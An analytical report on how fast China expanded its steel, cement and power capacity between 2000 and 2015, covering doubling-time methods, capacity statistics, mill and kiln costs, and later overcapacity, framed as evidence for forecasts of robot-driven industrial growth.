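# China's steel, cement and power buildout from 2000 to 2015 as a speed record for peacetime industry

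## What was built, and what counts as a speed record

Between 2000 and 2015, China's yearly production of crude steel (steel in its first solid form) rose from 128.5 million tonnes to 803.8 million, and its cement production rose from 597 million tonnes to about 2.36 billion. Its power station capacity grew from 299 gigawatts (GW) to 1,508. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the power of one large generating unit. Chinese firms also built most of the world's solar panel factories. The steel and cement figures come from the National Bureau of Statistics of China, in *Principal Aggregate Indicators on National Economic and Social Development* for 2000 and the *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2016) for 2015. The power figures come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

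China's buildout is useful to people forecasting a robot economy, a hypothetical one in which AI and machines do all the work, including making more machines. Such an economy would grow by building factories, which take steel, cement and electricity. Since nobody has ever observed one, forecasters rely on past expansions that resemble it in some respect. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) collects surges such as American fighter planes and synthetic rubber in the Second World War. *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), a research note on how fast robots could multiply, points to solar panels, smartphones and electric cars. China's buildout differs in that it happened in peacetime, in the heaviest industries, and lasted a decade and a half. It shows a speed that ordinary engineers, workers and managers have reached, though not how fast industry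 could grow in principle.

### Output and capacity

Output is what an industry produced in a year. Capacity is what its plants could produce in a year running as designed. The utilisation rate is output divided by capacity.

The words "as designed" can be interpreted in more than one way. The usual source for steel is the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes economic statistics. It defines capacity as the theoretical maximum output of the equipment, with no allowance for maintenance or for metal lost during production (Mabashi 2019, *Latest developments in steelmaking capacity*). Even a steel industry producing as much as it can will therefore have a utilisation rate well under 100%. The highest global rate between 2000 and 2018 was 85.3%, in 2006. Many mills need about 80% to be economically sustainable, according to *Overcapacity in Steel* (Brun 2016), a Duke University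 study sponsored by an alliance of American manufacturers and steelworkers.

The OECD also counts capacity at the end of the calendar year, which understates utilisation in a fast-growing industry. If capacity rises steadily from 100 to 120 during a year and every plant runs full, output will be about 110 and the published utilisation rate will be 92%. Idle furnaces stay in the count until their owners close them for good, normally by dismantling them. The Chinese totals leave out induction furnaces that the authorities classed as illegal, so they understate how much steel the country could melt.

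Output and capacity can move in opposite directions. According to Mabashi's paper, world steel output fell by 104 million tonnes in 2009, when much of the world was in recession, while steelmaking capacity rose by 93 million tonnes. Similarly, the National Bureau of Statistics of China reported that the country's generating capacity grew by 10.5% in 2015, while the amount of electricity generated grew by only 0.3%.

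The net addition to capacity in a year is the capacity opened minus the capacity closed, but published figures for "additions" are often gross. *Coal-Fired Generation Overcapacity in China* (2016) draws this distinction for power stations and warns that the China Electricity Council, the source of much of the data, often publishes changes in capacity, additions and retirements that do not agree with one another. The safest method is to subtract one year-end total from the next in the same series. The council's totals, as they appear in China Energy Portal's *2015 detailed electricity statistics*, rose from 1,378.9 GW to 1,525.3 GW in 2015, a net addition of 146 GW. The statistics bureau's total for the end of 2015 is 17 GW lower, but its growth rate implies a similar net addition of 143 GW. Subtracting the council's 2014 total from the bureau's 2015 total would give only 129 GW, an understatement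 equal to the capacity of more than a dozen large generating units.

A similar slip appears in the often-quoted claim that China's steel "capacity" grew from 130 million tonnes to over 800 million. Both numbers are output. Capacity in 2015 was much higher, at 1,150 million tonnes on the OECD's count. Capacity in 2000 is harder to pin down. The Economic Policy Institute's *Why Global Steel Surpluses Warrant U.S. Section 232 Import Measures*, a paper in favour of American steel tariffs, puts the growth from 2000 to 2019 at 418%, or 930 million tonnes, which implies a starting point of about 222 million. That figure needs some caution, because it would mean that Chinese mills ran at 58% of capacity in 2000, when the world average was almost 80%. The paper's growth figures also put the 2019 total near 1,150 million tonnes, whereas Mabashi gives 1,023 million for 2018, so the two probably use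 different editions of the OECD's data.

Some sources confuse capacity with output at only one end of the comparison. Opportimes' *China's Steel Production Capacity* (2026), a trade news article, reports that capacity rose from 131.8 million tonnes in 2000 to over 1,000 million in 2019. The 2019 figure is capacity, but the 2000 figure is within 3% of that year's output and is probably an output figure, so the article overstates the growth in capacity.

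### Doubling time

The doubling time is the number of years a quantity needs to double at a given growth rate. If something doubles every T years, then in t years it doubles t/T times, so its final size is the starting size multiplied by 2 to the power t/T. Taking natural logarithms (ln) and solving for T gives the formula that the rest of the report uses:

T = t × ln 2 / ln(end / start)

An invented industry that makes 100 units in one year and 400 units ten years later has doubled its output twice, so its doubling time is five years. The formula gives the same answer, since ln 4 is twice ln 2 and 10 divided by 2 is 5. Its growth rate is about 15% a year. At 10% a year the doubling time is 7.3 years, and at 41% it is two years.

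The formula uses only the two end points, so a careless or motivated choice of them can distort the result. Here is one path the invented industry might have taken, with a slump in its first year.

| Year | Output | Change on the year before | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 80 | −20 | −20% |
| 2 | 100 | +20 | 25% |
| 3 | 130 | +30 | 30% |
| 4 | 170 | +40 | 31% |
| 5 | 220 | +50 | 29% |
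| 6 | 280 | +60 | 27% |
| 7 | 325 | +45 | 16% |
| 8 | 360 | +35 | 11% |
| 9 | 385 | +25 | 7% |
| 10 | 400 | +15 | 4% |

Suppose an industry's output falls from 100 units in year 0 to 80 in year 1, then rises to 400 by year 10. Measured from year 0, output doubles every five years. Measured from year 1, it doubles every 3.9 years. If output had also risen slowly from 95 units to 100 over the five years before year 0, measuring from the start of that period would give a doubling time of 7.2 years. All three figures are correct. Starting in year 1 makes growth look fastest because it counts the recovery from 80 units to 100, which needed no new plant, only the restarting of idle machines.

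A tiny starting base distorts the result far more. Suppose instead that five years before year 0 the industry was a single pilot plant that made one unit. Growing from 1 unit to 100 in five years takes 6.6 doublings, or one every nine months. Over the full fifteen years, from 1 unit to 400, the doubling time is 1.7 years instead of the five found before, so growth looks three times as fast even though the last ten years are unchanged. Nearly all of the extra speed comes from a period in which the industry added 99 units.

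Robot production now shows the same effect of a small starting base. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that the number has been doubling every six months. Production of robotic arms, an industry decades old, stood at about 570,000 and was doubling every eight years. Denain and Rivière attribute the humanoid trend to a "tiny, anomalous base", with most buyers wanting the machines for research or marketing, and consider any extrapolation speculative. China already made about 15% of the world's steel in 2000, so a small base explains little of its later growth in steel, whereas its solar panel manufacturing began from next to nothing.

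Errors in the start and end figures also affect the doubling time, though the logarithm in the calculation reduces their effect. The Opportimes figures, which use output at one end and capacity at the other, imply that Chinese steel capacity doubled every 6.5 years between 2000 and 2019. The Economic Policy Institute's growth rate, which uses capacity at both ends, implies 8.0 years.

### Most added and fastest doubled

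"The fastest buildout in history" can mean the largest amount ever added in one year, in tonnes or gigawatts, or the shortest doubling time. The two records often belong to different industries and countries.

In 2015, China added more thermal power capacity than solar, but solar capacity grew at a much higher rate. Based on the growth rates in the statistics bureau's communiqué, thermal power stations, most of them coal-fired, had a net addition of about 72 GW that year, four times the roughly 18 GW added in solar. Thermal capacity grew by 7.8%, a rate at which it would double in a little over nine years, while grid-connected solar capacity grew by 73.7%, fast enough to double in 15 months.

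The amount a country adds in a year is its existing output multiplied by its growth rate. A country that makes 800 million tonnes of something and grows by 10% adds 80 million tonnes. A country that makes 10 million tonnes and doubles its output every year adds 10 million in the first year and doesn't add 80 million until the fourth. So a very large country can set the world record for tonnes added with a growth rate that many smaller countries have beaten. It can also keep breaking its own record while its growth rate falls. In the table above, the largest addition came in year 6, when the growth rate had been falling for two years.

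A country's size strongly affects the record for amount added but not the record for doubling time, which depends only on a ratio. Forecasters of a robot economy mostly care about doubling time, because they want to know how long a set of machines would take to make a second set like itself. Forethought therefore states its estimates as the time the number of robots takes to double. The amount added is still useful because it shows how much material mines, ports and building sites have handled in one year, and anyone forecasting ten times as much has to explain where it would come from.

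Doubling times are also hard to compare because people count different things. Forethought counts the robots in existence and says the latest doubling took six years, while Denain and Rivière count robots made per year. In an industry that has grown at a steady rate for a long time, both figures double at about the same pace. After a sudden change in growth they can differ for years, because old machines remain in the total while annual production has already jumped.

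### The three measures

For every case, the following sections give the doubling time over the whole period, the doubling time over the fastest five years, and the largest one-year addition.

The doubling time over the whole period is the measure least likely to exaggerate growth, because for the Chinese cases the dates are fixed in advance and the slow years at the end count along with the fast ones. But it can hide a spurt. The invented industry doubled every five years overall, yet its output rose from 80 units in year 1 to 280 in year 6, a doubling time of 2.8 years. A five-year window is long enough that a single freak year cannot set the figure, and short enough to catch a boom. A window that opens in a slump deserves a second look, for the reason already given. The slump hardly matters in this example, because the doubling time from year 2, when output was back at its old level, to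 year 7 is 2.9 years.

The largest one-year addition here is 60 units, in year 6. For steel and cement, this measure is the biggest rise in output from one year to the next. For power stations, it is the biggest net addition to capacity in a year, because their output varies with demand and, for dams, wind and solar, with the weather.

An industry that grew fourfold from 2000 to 2015 doubled every 7.5 years, and one that grew eightfold doubled every five.

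## Steel

China's crude steel output grew a little over sixfold between 2000 and 2015, doubling every 5.7 years on average. At the 1990s growth rate, doubling took ten and a half years. Output grew about 23% a year between 2001 and 2006, fast enough to double every 3.4 years, but at the 2010 to 2015 growth rate doubling would have taken fifteen years.

These calculations use the World Steel Association's yearly figures, as given in the Economic Policy Institute's *Crude steel production by country, 1980–2013*. Output had risen every year since 1981, so the fastest five years did not begin in a slump.

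China's largest one-year increase in steel output was 83 million tonnes, or 30%, in 2005. The United States made 95 million tonnes in total that year. The rest of the world took thirteen years, from 2000 to 2013, to add 82 million tonnes.

A later correction makes that record slightly uncertain. China first put its 2013 output at 779.0 million tonnes and a year later raised the figure to 815.4 million, according to *World Crude Steel Output Rose by 1.2% in 2014* (2015), a notice from AIST, an American association of steel engineers. Subtracting the published 2012 total from the corrected figure gives a rise of 99 million tonnes in 2013, which would beat 2005, while the original figure gives a rise of only 62 million. Some of the 36 million tonnes added probably came from mills that were already running, uncounted, in 2012, so 2005 is the safer choice for the record.

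### Capacity

China's steel capacity grew faster than its output after 2005. Sekiguchi, Otsuka and colleagues (2016), in *Capacity Developments in the World Steel Industry*, an OECD paper, put capacity at 423.8 million tonnes at the end of 2005 and 1,140 million at the end of 2014. This increase of 716 million tonnes was four fifths of the capacity added outside the OECD in those years. Mabashi (2018), in *Recent developments in steelmaking capacity*, found that China's capacity peaked a year later at 1,150.1 million tonnes.

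| Year | Output (million tonnes) | Capacity (million tonnes) | Utilisation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 128.5 | about 160 (estimate) | about 80% (assumed) |
| 2005 | 355.8 | 423.8 | 84% |
| 2007 | 489.7 | 588.5 | 83% |
| 2009 | 577.1 | 718.0 | 80% |
| 2012 | 716.5 | 959.9 | 75% |
| 2014 | 822.7 | 1,140.0 | 72% |
| 2015 | 803.8 | 1,150.1 | 70% |

The weak point is the figure for 2000, when the Economic Policy Institute's growth rate implies that China had 222 million tonnes of capacity. This also conflicts with an older OECD count, which gave a group of countries labelled "South East Asia" 203.3 million tonnes of capacity in the middle of 1998, running at around 80%. The group must have included China, because the Asian countries outside the OECD made 164 million tonnes of steel in 1998, which is 81% of 203.3 million, and without China they made only 50 million. So unless the OECD later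 changed its method, China, India, Taiwan and their neighbours together had less capacity in 1998 than the institute's figure gives China alone two years later.

If Chinese mills also ran at 80% of capacity in 2000, their capacity was about 160 million tonnes a year. It then doubled every 5.3 years on average from 2000 to 2015, and every 3.6 years from 2000 to 2005. Any starting figure between 150 and 175 million tonnes gives similar doubling times, 5.1 to 5.5 years for the whole period and 3.3 to 3.9 years for the first five years.

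In the OECD's figures, the more cautious record for China's largest one-year addition to steel capacity is about 100 million tonnes, in 2007. The figures show a larger rise of 146 million tonnes in 2013, but it looks suspicious. Capacity had risen by an average of 81 million tonnes a year over the previous three years, and it rose by only 34 million the year after. The 2013 jump also came in the same year as the correction to output, so it may partly reflect mills that the OECD had missed until then.

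| Measure | Output | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, 2000–2015 | 5.7 years | about 5.3 years |
| Doubling time, fastest five years | 3.4 years (2001–2006) | about 3.6 years (2000–2005) |
| Largest one-year addition | 83 million tonnes (2005) | about 100 million tonnes (2007) |

### From ore to steel

Iron ore is mostly iron oxide, and a steelmaker's main job is to strip the oxygen out. The work starts with coal. Baking it without air turns it into coke, a hard and nearly pure form of carbon. Workers also heat the finer ore until it sticks together in lumps, so that gas can flow between them. They then feed coke, ore and limestone into the top of a blast furnace, a tall brick-lined tower, and blow very hot air in near the bottom. The coke burns to carbon monoxide, which rises through the ore and takes away its oxygen:

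Fe₂O₃ + 3 CO → 2 Fe + 3 CO₂

Liquid iron collects at the bottom of the furnace. The limestone combines with the leftover rock to form slag, which floats on top. The iron, called pig iron, contains about 4% carbon and is too brittle for most uses.

A basic oxygen furnace, a large open pot, turns the pig iron into steel. The crew fills it with liquid iron and some scrap, then lowers a pipe and blows in pure oxygen, which burns off most of the carbon. The burning carbon supplies the heat, so the process needs no other fuel, and a batch takes less than an hour. A casting machine then cools the liquid into slabs or bars, which statisticians count as crude steel. Rolling mills press these into sheets, beams and rods.

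Baosteel, a large state firm, chose this route for its mill at Zhanjiang, on the south coast. The mill was designed with two blast furnaces to make 8.2 million tonnes of iron a year and three oxygen furnaces to make 8.9 million tonnes of steel, with scrap making up most of the difference. Each oxygen furnace holds 350 tonnes, so each must finish about 23 batches a day, every day of the year, to reach the design figure.

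Steel can also be made in an electric arc furnace, which melts scrap directly and avoids the need for coke, ore and blast furnaces. But scrap comes from old cars, machines and buildings, and a country that has only recently begun to use much steel has few of those to break up. According to the International Iron and Steel Institute's *Steel Statistical Yearbook 2005* (2005), the United States made 100 million tonnes of steel in 2004 with only 42 million tonnes of pig iron, while China made 272 million tonnes with 252 million. For nearly every tonne of steel it added, China therefore had to build the whole production chain, from coke ovens to casting machines.

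The same yearbook shows that Chinese mills finished switching from ingots to continuous casting just before steel output grew fastest. In 1995 they still poured 51% of their steel into ingots, blocks that they had to reheat and roll again, which wasted metal and energy. That share fell to 12% by 2000 and 4% by 2004. The rest went through continuous casting machines, which turn liquid steel into a long strand that workers cut to length. Most mills built during the boom could start with the newer method instead of converting to it.

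### What a mill needs

A new mill of this kind needs a large site with a port or a good railway, a steady supply of ore and coking coal, water, a strong electricity connection, an oxygen plant, permits, money, and several thousand tonnes of specialised machinery. Projects elsewhere were delayed when one of these was missing. Sekiguchi and colleagues found that investors had put off 2 million tonnes of capacity in Africa because of problems with power connections, and a similar amount in the Middle East for lack of power or money. In Egypt, a steelmaking shop planned for 2011 opened in 2014, after political unrest and cuts in gas and electricity. In India, mills on new sites progressed slowly because firms struggled to buy land and get environmental and forest permits, so most growth came from extending old mills.

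Chinese machinery makers and engineering firms could supply most of what a steel mill needed, so foreign suppliers and governments had little power to delay construction. In Iran, by contrast, a state company began eight small steelworks in 2006, but several stopped because sanctions kept it from importing the technology. Mabashi's list of projects, compiled more than a decade later, still showed some of the eight as planned.

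Steelmakers also repeated designs. Three state firms began large coastal mills in 2012 and 2013 with nearly interchangeable plans. Each mill has two blast furnaces, with volumes of 5,050, 5,200 and 5,100 cubic metres at the three sites respectively, and each was meant to make between 8.5 and 9.2 million tonnes of steel a year. Engineers who have designed one such plant can reuse most of the work on the next, and suppliers can make the same parts again.

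### Cost and building time

The best evidence on cost comes from the budgets that Sekiguchi and colleagues collected. The table compares the three coastal mills with three that foreign companies were building at about the same time. It uses exchange rates typical of those years, about 6.2 yuan and 64 rupees to the dollar.

| Mill | Steel capacity (million tonnes a year) | Budget | Budget per tonne of capacity | Start of work | Start of steelmaking |
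|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhanjiang, China | 8.9 | 41.5 billion yuan | $750 | May 2012 | due in 2015 |
| Fangchenggang, China | 9.2 | 64.0 billion yuan | $1,120 | May 2012 | after mid-2015 |
| Rizhao, China | 8.5 | 56.8 billion yuan | $1,080 | June 2013 | due in 2016–17 |
| Ha Tinh, Vietnam | 7.0 | $10 billion | $1,430 | December 2012 | 2017 |
| Pecém, Brazil | 3.0 | $4.3 billion | $1,430 | – | due in 2016 |
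| Kalinganagar, India | 3.0 | 400 billion rupees | $2,100 | January 2011 | due in 2016 |

The Chinese mills cost roughly $980 per tonne of yearly capacity on average, about two thirds of the figure for Vietnam and Brazil and less than half of that for India. Part of the gap with India comes from size, since a large mill spreads the cost of its port, power station and offices over more steel. Size can't explain the gap with Vietnam, where the first stage was nearly as big as the Chinese plants. The comparison with Brazil probably understates China's advantage, because the Brazilian mill makes only slabs, while the Chinese budgets include rolling mills.

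These figures are budgets, not final costs, and companies differ in whether they count land, roads and harbours. The three Chinese mills are also unusual because they were built late in the boom to make high-quality sheet for cars and appliances, so their budgets are a poor guide to what an ordinary mill for construction steel cost in 2003.

China's advantage in building time is smaller than its advantage in cost. Baosteel expected to make steel at Zhanjiang about three years after work began. The Vietnamese mill took between four and five years and the Indian one was due to take about five. But the other two Chinese projects ran late or were built out of sequence. At Fangchenggang, the Wuhan steel company first opened the last stage, a mill that rolls finished sheet, and ran it from June 2015, before the blast furnaces were finished. Mabashi listed Shandong Iron and Steel's Rizhao project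 as still under construction in a survey of data up to the end of 2017, four and a half years after work began.

China expanded its steel capacity quickly mainly by building many large mills at once, not by building each one much faster than anyone else could. Between 2005 and 2014, capacity grew by an average of 80 million tonnes a year, equal to nine mills the size of Zhanjiang. If each took three and a half years to build, about thirty had to be under construction at any time.

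China's steel industry grew 23% a year between 2001 and 2006, a rate at which an industry doubles in about three and a half years. The capacity that must be under construction to sustain this growth depends on the construction lag, the time between committing materials to a plant and the plant starting to produce. If the lag is three and a half years, the capacity under construction must equal all the capacity already operating. If it is a year and a half, the capacity under construction needs to be only about a third as large. A short lag therefore matters most when growth is fastest, which gave small mills an advantage because they had shorter lags.

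### Small private mills and large state firms

Private steelmakers multiplied in these years in Hebei, the province around Beijing, and Jiangsu, north of Shanghai. Tangshan Jianlong, in Hebei, began in 2000 by taking over a nearly bankrupt local mill and grew to make 6.5 million tonnes a year. A firm like this could add one modest furnace at a time and use the profits to pay for the next, while a state firm building a new coastal mill had to wait for a site, a port and several billion dollars.

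There is no full register of the small mills from the boom years, but the list of closures in Mabashi's paper shows what they were like when they shut. Its roughly 110 entries for China in 2016, taken from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, total about 70 million tonnes of capacity. The average closure removed around 650,000 tonnes, a fourteenth of Zhanjiang's capacity. Three quarters of the closures were below a million tonnes, and only two were above 2 million. At least twenty were in Hebei and about ten in Jiangsu.

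The list of closures includes state firms as well as private ones. Seven entries belong to Baowu, which the government formed by merging Baosteel with the Wuhan firm. They total 6.2 million tonnes, less than the capacity of the new mill at Zhanjiang alone. The list can't settle whether private or state mills made better use of their equipment, because it doesn't cover the efficiency of the surviving private mills and is biased towards the plants that officials most wanted to shut. It does show that many separate decisions lay behind the national total. In a draft policy that Sekiguchi and colleagues describe, the industry ministry hoped to raise the ten largest firms' share of output above 60% only by 2025.

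### Iron ore

A blast furnace needs about 1.6 tonnes of ore for each tonne of iron. China's pig iron output rose from 131 million tonnes in 2000 to 252 million in 2004, according to the International Iron and Steel Institute. At that ratio, the increase required about 190 million tonnes more ore a year by 2004. The rest of the world raised its pig iron output by 22 million tonnes over the same period. China therefore accounted for about 85% of the growth in world demand for blast furnace ore.

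Sekiguchi and colleagues describe how China's steel industry, which had traditionally built its mills inland beside ore deposits, moved towards the coast because domestic ore supplies had become insufficient and coastal mills could receive ore by ship. The first two large coastal mills were Bayuquan in Liaoning, which opened in 2008, and Caofeidian in Hebei, which opened in 2010. The mills at Zhanjiang, Fangchenggang and Rizhao were built on the coast for the same reasons. Baosteel chose Zhanjiang partly because its port made importing ore easy.

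Iron ore prices rose several-fold between the early 2000s and 2011. Mining companies, mainly in Australia and Brazil, responded by building new mines, railways and ports, but these took years to finish. Until then, China's steelmakers were bidding against other buyers for a supply that could grow only slowly. Prices fell steeply once the new mines were shipping ore and Chinese demand had stopped growing.

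China's steelmakers kept building despite having to pay more for the foreign ore they depended on. The record for tonnes of steel added therefore also depended on mines, trains and ships in other countries. Many of these had room to expand because the steel industry outside China was hardly growing. A worldwide expansion of the same kind could not draw on outside suppliers.

### Steel outside the statistics

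China also made steel that never entered its official figures, by melting scrap in induction furnaces. An induction furnace uses a coil carrying alternating current to create electric currents in the scrap, which melt it. The furnaces are cheap and small enough for a workshop, but they do not blow oxygen through the metal, so most of the impurities in the scrap stay in the steel. Some of this steel went into reinforcing bars for buildings.

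In 2017 China's industry ministry reported that it had eliminated 140 million tonnes of induction furnace capacity. Mabashi notes that these closures were in addition to the government's target for closing recorded plants. Including the furnaces would raise recorded capacity for 2015 by 12%, to about 1,290 million tonnes.

The effect of the unreported furnaces on output growth depends on how hard they ran and how many already existed in 2000. If they ran at half capacity in 2015, China made 874 million tonnes of steel that year instead of the official 804 million. If none existed in 2000, output then doubled every 5.4 years instead of every 5.7, or every 5.2 years if the furnaces ran at full capacity in 2015. Workshops were probably melting scrap in 2000 as well, and if they made the same share of the country's steel then as in 2015, the doubling time doesn't change. The official growth rate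 may therefore be a little too low, but the missing steel can't change the doubling time by more than about half a year.

Uncounted steel could distort the figures after 2015 more than the earlier ones. When the workshops closed, builders had to buy from mills that did report their output, so official production rose even if the amount of steel in use did not. Recorded output was 960.8 million tonnes in 2025, 157 million more than in 2015, according to the World Steel Association's *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026). If the induction furnaces had been running at half capacity, nearly half of that rise only replaced uncounted steel.

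### The overshoot

Chinese mills used 84% of their capacity in 2005 but only 72.2% in 2014. Output rose by 81 tonnes for every 100 tonnes of new capacity between 2005 and 2007, but by only 60 between 2007 and 2014. Sekiguchi and colleagues attribute the excess to overly optimistic estimates of future demand. Such errors were expensive because mills took years to build. Construction of the three coastal mills began in 2012 and 2013. In 2014, before any of them was making steel, Chinese steel demand fell for the first time since 1995 as the property market slowed.

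By 2015 the gap between China's steel capacity and its output had reached 346 million tonnes, nearly the combined output of the European Union, the United States and Japan. If 85% utilisation is a realistic ceiling, about 175 million tonnes of that gap was usable capacity standing idle.

Blast furnaces make the surplus worse because they run day and night for years and can be seriously damaged if they go cold, so an owner who is losing money may still prefer to keep producing. Much of the surplus went abroad. The U.S. International Trade Administration's *Steel Exports Report* shows that China exported a record 110 million tonnes in 2015, 20.5% more than in 2014. The value of those exports fell by 11.4%, so the average price dropped by about a quarter.

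In October 2013 the government ordered the closure of 80 million tonnes of steel capacity by the end of 2017, and the industry ministry's draft policy aimed for a utilisation rate of 80% by that year. Capacity still grew in both 2014 and 2015. The large closures came in 2016 and 2017, after planners had set a new target of closing 100 to 150 million tonnes by 2020. Official capacity fell to 1,047.9 million tonnes at the end of 2017, 9% below the peak. Sekiguchi and colleagues had projected 1,168 million tonnes for that date, based on projects under way when they made the estimate. Some firms opened plants even during the closures. The closures on Mabashi's list for 2016 total about 10 million tonnes more than that year's net fall in capacity, which suggests that roughly that much new capacity started up.

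Estimates differ on whether Chinese steel capacity fell in 2016. *Iron and Steel*, a US Geological Survey yearbook chapter (Fenton and Tuck 2019), put it at 1,165 million tonnes, slightly higher than in 2015, while the OECD reported a fall of 61 million tonnes. Closures are hard to count because a company may report a furnace as closed whether it has stopped it, sold it or replaced it with a larger one.

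The reduction did not last. The OECD's *Global steelmaking capacity reaches new highs* puts China's capacity back at 1,146.5 million tonnes in 2021, nearly level with the 2015 peak. In that year the government required companies to close old capacity before adding new, and generally to close more than they added. Companies met the rule by closing plants that were barely running or had already stopped, so the closures often removed little or no real production. The government suspended the scheme in 2024. A draft from October 2025 would let firms count a closure only if they showed that the plant had been operating, and would require them to dismantle 1.5 tonnes of capacity for each new tonne of blast furnace steelmaking.

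In 2025 China had 1,135.5 million tonnes of steel capacity, 1% less than in 2015, but made 20% more steel. Its mills ran at about 85% of capacity. That level of output depended on foreign buyers. The OECD's *Steel market and industry prospects* reports that Chinese steel demand fell by 6.9% in 2025 as the property market continued to shrink, while exports surged to record highs (OECD, 2026). In the first half of 2026, falling production in China pulled world output down by 0.7%, according to S&P Global's *Global steel output edges up as African surge offsets Mideast drop* (2026).

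World steelmaking capacity exceeded output by 640 million tonnes in 2025. China accounted for 175 million tonnes of that excess, just over a quarter. India added more capacity than any other country between 2021 and 2025. The OECD expects the world excess to reach 745 million tonnes by 2028. Chinese firms have projects under way or planned that could add up to 38.6 million tonnes of capacity by then, before any closures.

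## Cement

China's cement output rose from 597 million tonnes in 2000 to a peak of 2.48 billion in 2014, then fell to about 2.36 billion in 2015. Between 2000 and 2015 it doubled every 7.6 years on average, growing more slowly than steel output.

| Measure | Cement output | Steel output |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, 2000–2015 | 7.6 years | 5.7 years |
| Doubling time, fastest five years | 5.5 years (2002–2007) | 3.4 years (2001–2006) |
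| Largest one-year addition | 238 million tonnes (2010) | 83 million tonnes (2005) |

The yearly cement figures up to 2010 come from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *14-23 Output of Industrial Products by Region*. The 2014 peak is also the bureau's figure, as reported by the trade magazine World Cement (2015).

China's output rose by 238 million tonnes in 2010, more than India, the second-largest producer, made in that whole year. The United States has never made more than 99 million tonnes in a year. It is uncertain which year holds the record, because Van Oss (2016), in *Cement*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) yearbook chapter, gives a lower figure for 2010 than the bureau does. By that figure, output rose by 178 million tonnes in 2010 and by a record 277 million in 2011. The two sources agree on 2009 and 2011, so the average annual rise over 2010 and 2011 is 228 million tonnes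 either way.

Chinese cement output grew faster in the early 1990s than at any time in the boom. It rose from 210 million tonnes in 1990 to 476 million in 1995, a doubling time of 4.2 years, then grew by less than 5% a year until 2000. By then China already made about 36% of the world's cement, according to van Oss's *Cement*, the USGS chapter for 2000. It made only 15% of the world's steel, so the cement industry had less catching up left to do.

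### From limestone to clinker

Cement is the powder that binds sand and gravel into concrete when water is added. Its main ingredient is limestone. Workers grind the limestone with smaller amounts of clay, sand and iron-bearing rock, then heat the mixture in a kiln to about 1,450°C. The heat first drives carbon dioxide out of the limestone and leaves lime:

CaCO₃ → CaO + CO₂

The lime then combines with silica from the other rocks to form calcium silicates, which leave the kiln as hard grey lumps called clinker. A mill grinds the clinker with about 5% gypsum to make ordinary cement. Many plants also grind in cheaper materials, such as slag from blast furnaces or ash from power stations, so a tonne of clinker can make well over a tonne of cement.

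The USGS measures a country's cement capacity in tonnes of clinker, which kilns produce, because a grinding mill without a kiln can only process clinker made elsewhere.

### Shaft kilns and rotary kilns

In 2000 most Chinese cement came from vertical shaft kilns, upright cylinders usually around ten metres tall. Workers feed balls of ground rock mixed with coal dust into the top, the coal burns as the balls sink, and clinker comes out at the bottom. A town could afford a shaft kiln, but each kiln made a few hundred tonnes a day at best, and the fire burned unevenly, so clinker quality varied.

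The kilns that replaced them are long, slightly tilted steel tubes that turn slowly while a flame burns at the lower end. The ground rock first falls through a tower of chambers called a preheater, where hot gas from the kiln heats it. In the most modern version, extra fuel burned in the tower drives off most of the rock's carbon dioxide, so a tube of a given size can handle far more rock. Chinese statistics call this the "new dry process" because the rock goes in as powder and not as a slurry, which wastes heat because its water has to be boiled off. Van Oss found that American wet kilns used 6.8 gigajoules of heat per tonne of clinker in 2012 and dry ones 3.9.

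| Year | Cement output (million tonnes) | Share from new dry kilns | Output from new dry kilns | Output from older kilns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 597 | about 12% | about 70 | about 525 |
| 2005 | 1,069 | 39.7% | 424 | 645 |
| 2010 | 1,882 | about 80% | about 1,510 | about 375 |
| 2015 | 2,360 | about 95% | about 2,240 | about 120 |

The 2005 share is the firmest in the table. The other shares are rounded estimates and could be several points out.

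Cement demand grew so fast from 2000 to 2005 that output from older types of kiln rose by about 120 million tonnes, either because owners built more of them or because they ran them harder. New kilns replaced the older types after 2005, and the older types' output fell by more than 500 million tonnes in a decade.

The industry built more than its net growth suggests. Total output rose by about 1,760 million tonnes between 2000 and 2015, while output from the new kilns rose by about 2,170 million, nearly a quarter more. After 2010 the gap was proportionally wider, with output from the new kilns rising by about 730 million tonnes and total output by only 480 million. Even these figures leave out shaft kilns built after 2000 and scrapped a few years later, as well as unused capacity at the new kilns.

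Output from the new kilns alone doubled every 1.9 years between 2000 and 2005, though from a small base. Between 2005 and 2010 it doubled every 2.7 years, starting from 424 million tonnes, more than four times what the United States made in 2005. Even this slower rate was faster than steel's in its best five years. The comparison slightly favours cement, because the new kilns took over some customers from closing plants and so did not need new demand for every tonne.

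### Building a kiln line

The standard production lines of the boom made 2,500 or 5,000 tonnes of clinker a day. A 5,000-tonne line running 310 days a year makes 1.55 million tonnes of clinker, enough for about 2 million tonnes of cement. In China such a line cost somewhere around 500 million yuan, or $60–75 million at the exchange rates of the time, and took between a year and eighteen months to build. These figures are rough, and costs varied with the site and the quarry, but the cost works out to about $35 per tonne of yearly cement capacity, compared with about $980 per tonne for the three coastal steel mills. Even at twice the estimated cost, a cement line would have cost less than a tenth as much per tonne as a steel mill.

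Sinoma, a state-owned engineering group, built many of the cement production lines. Its companies designed the plants, made much of the machinery and ran the construction, so they could reuse a design that worked in one province in another with few changes.

The growth in the new kilns' output between 2005 and 2010 equals the output of about 540 large lines producing 2 million tonnes a year each, or two new lines a week for five years. If each took fifteen months to build, about 135 would have been under construction at any time. The real number was higher, because many lines were smaller. Output from new kilns was doubling every 2.7 years, so with a fifteen-month construction time, the capacity under construction had to equal only a little over a third of the capacity already running. If construction had taken three and a half years, as it does for a big steel mill, it would have had to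 equal nearly one and a half times the running capacity.

Work could proceed at many sites at once because cement plants hardly depend on one another. Limestone is common, and plants sit beside their quarries because the rock is too heavy to haul far. In 2000, American plants used about 140 million tonnes of raw materials to make 78 million tonnes of clinker, according to van Oss, and got most of those materials locally. Cement is also cheap, at about $79 a tonne at American plants that year, so trucking it far quickly wipes out the profit.

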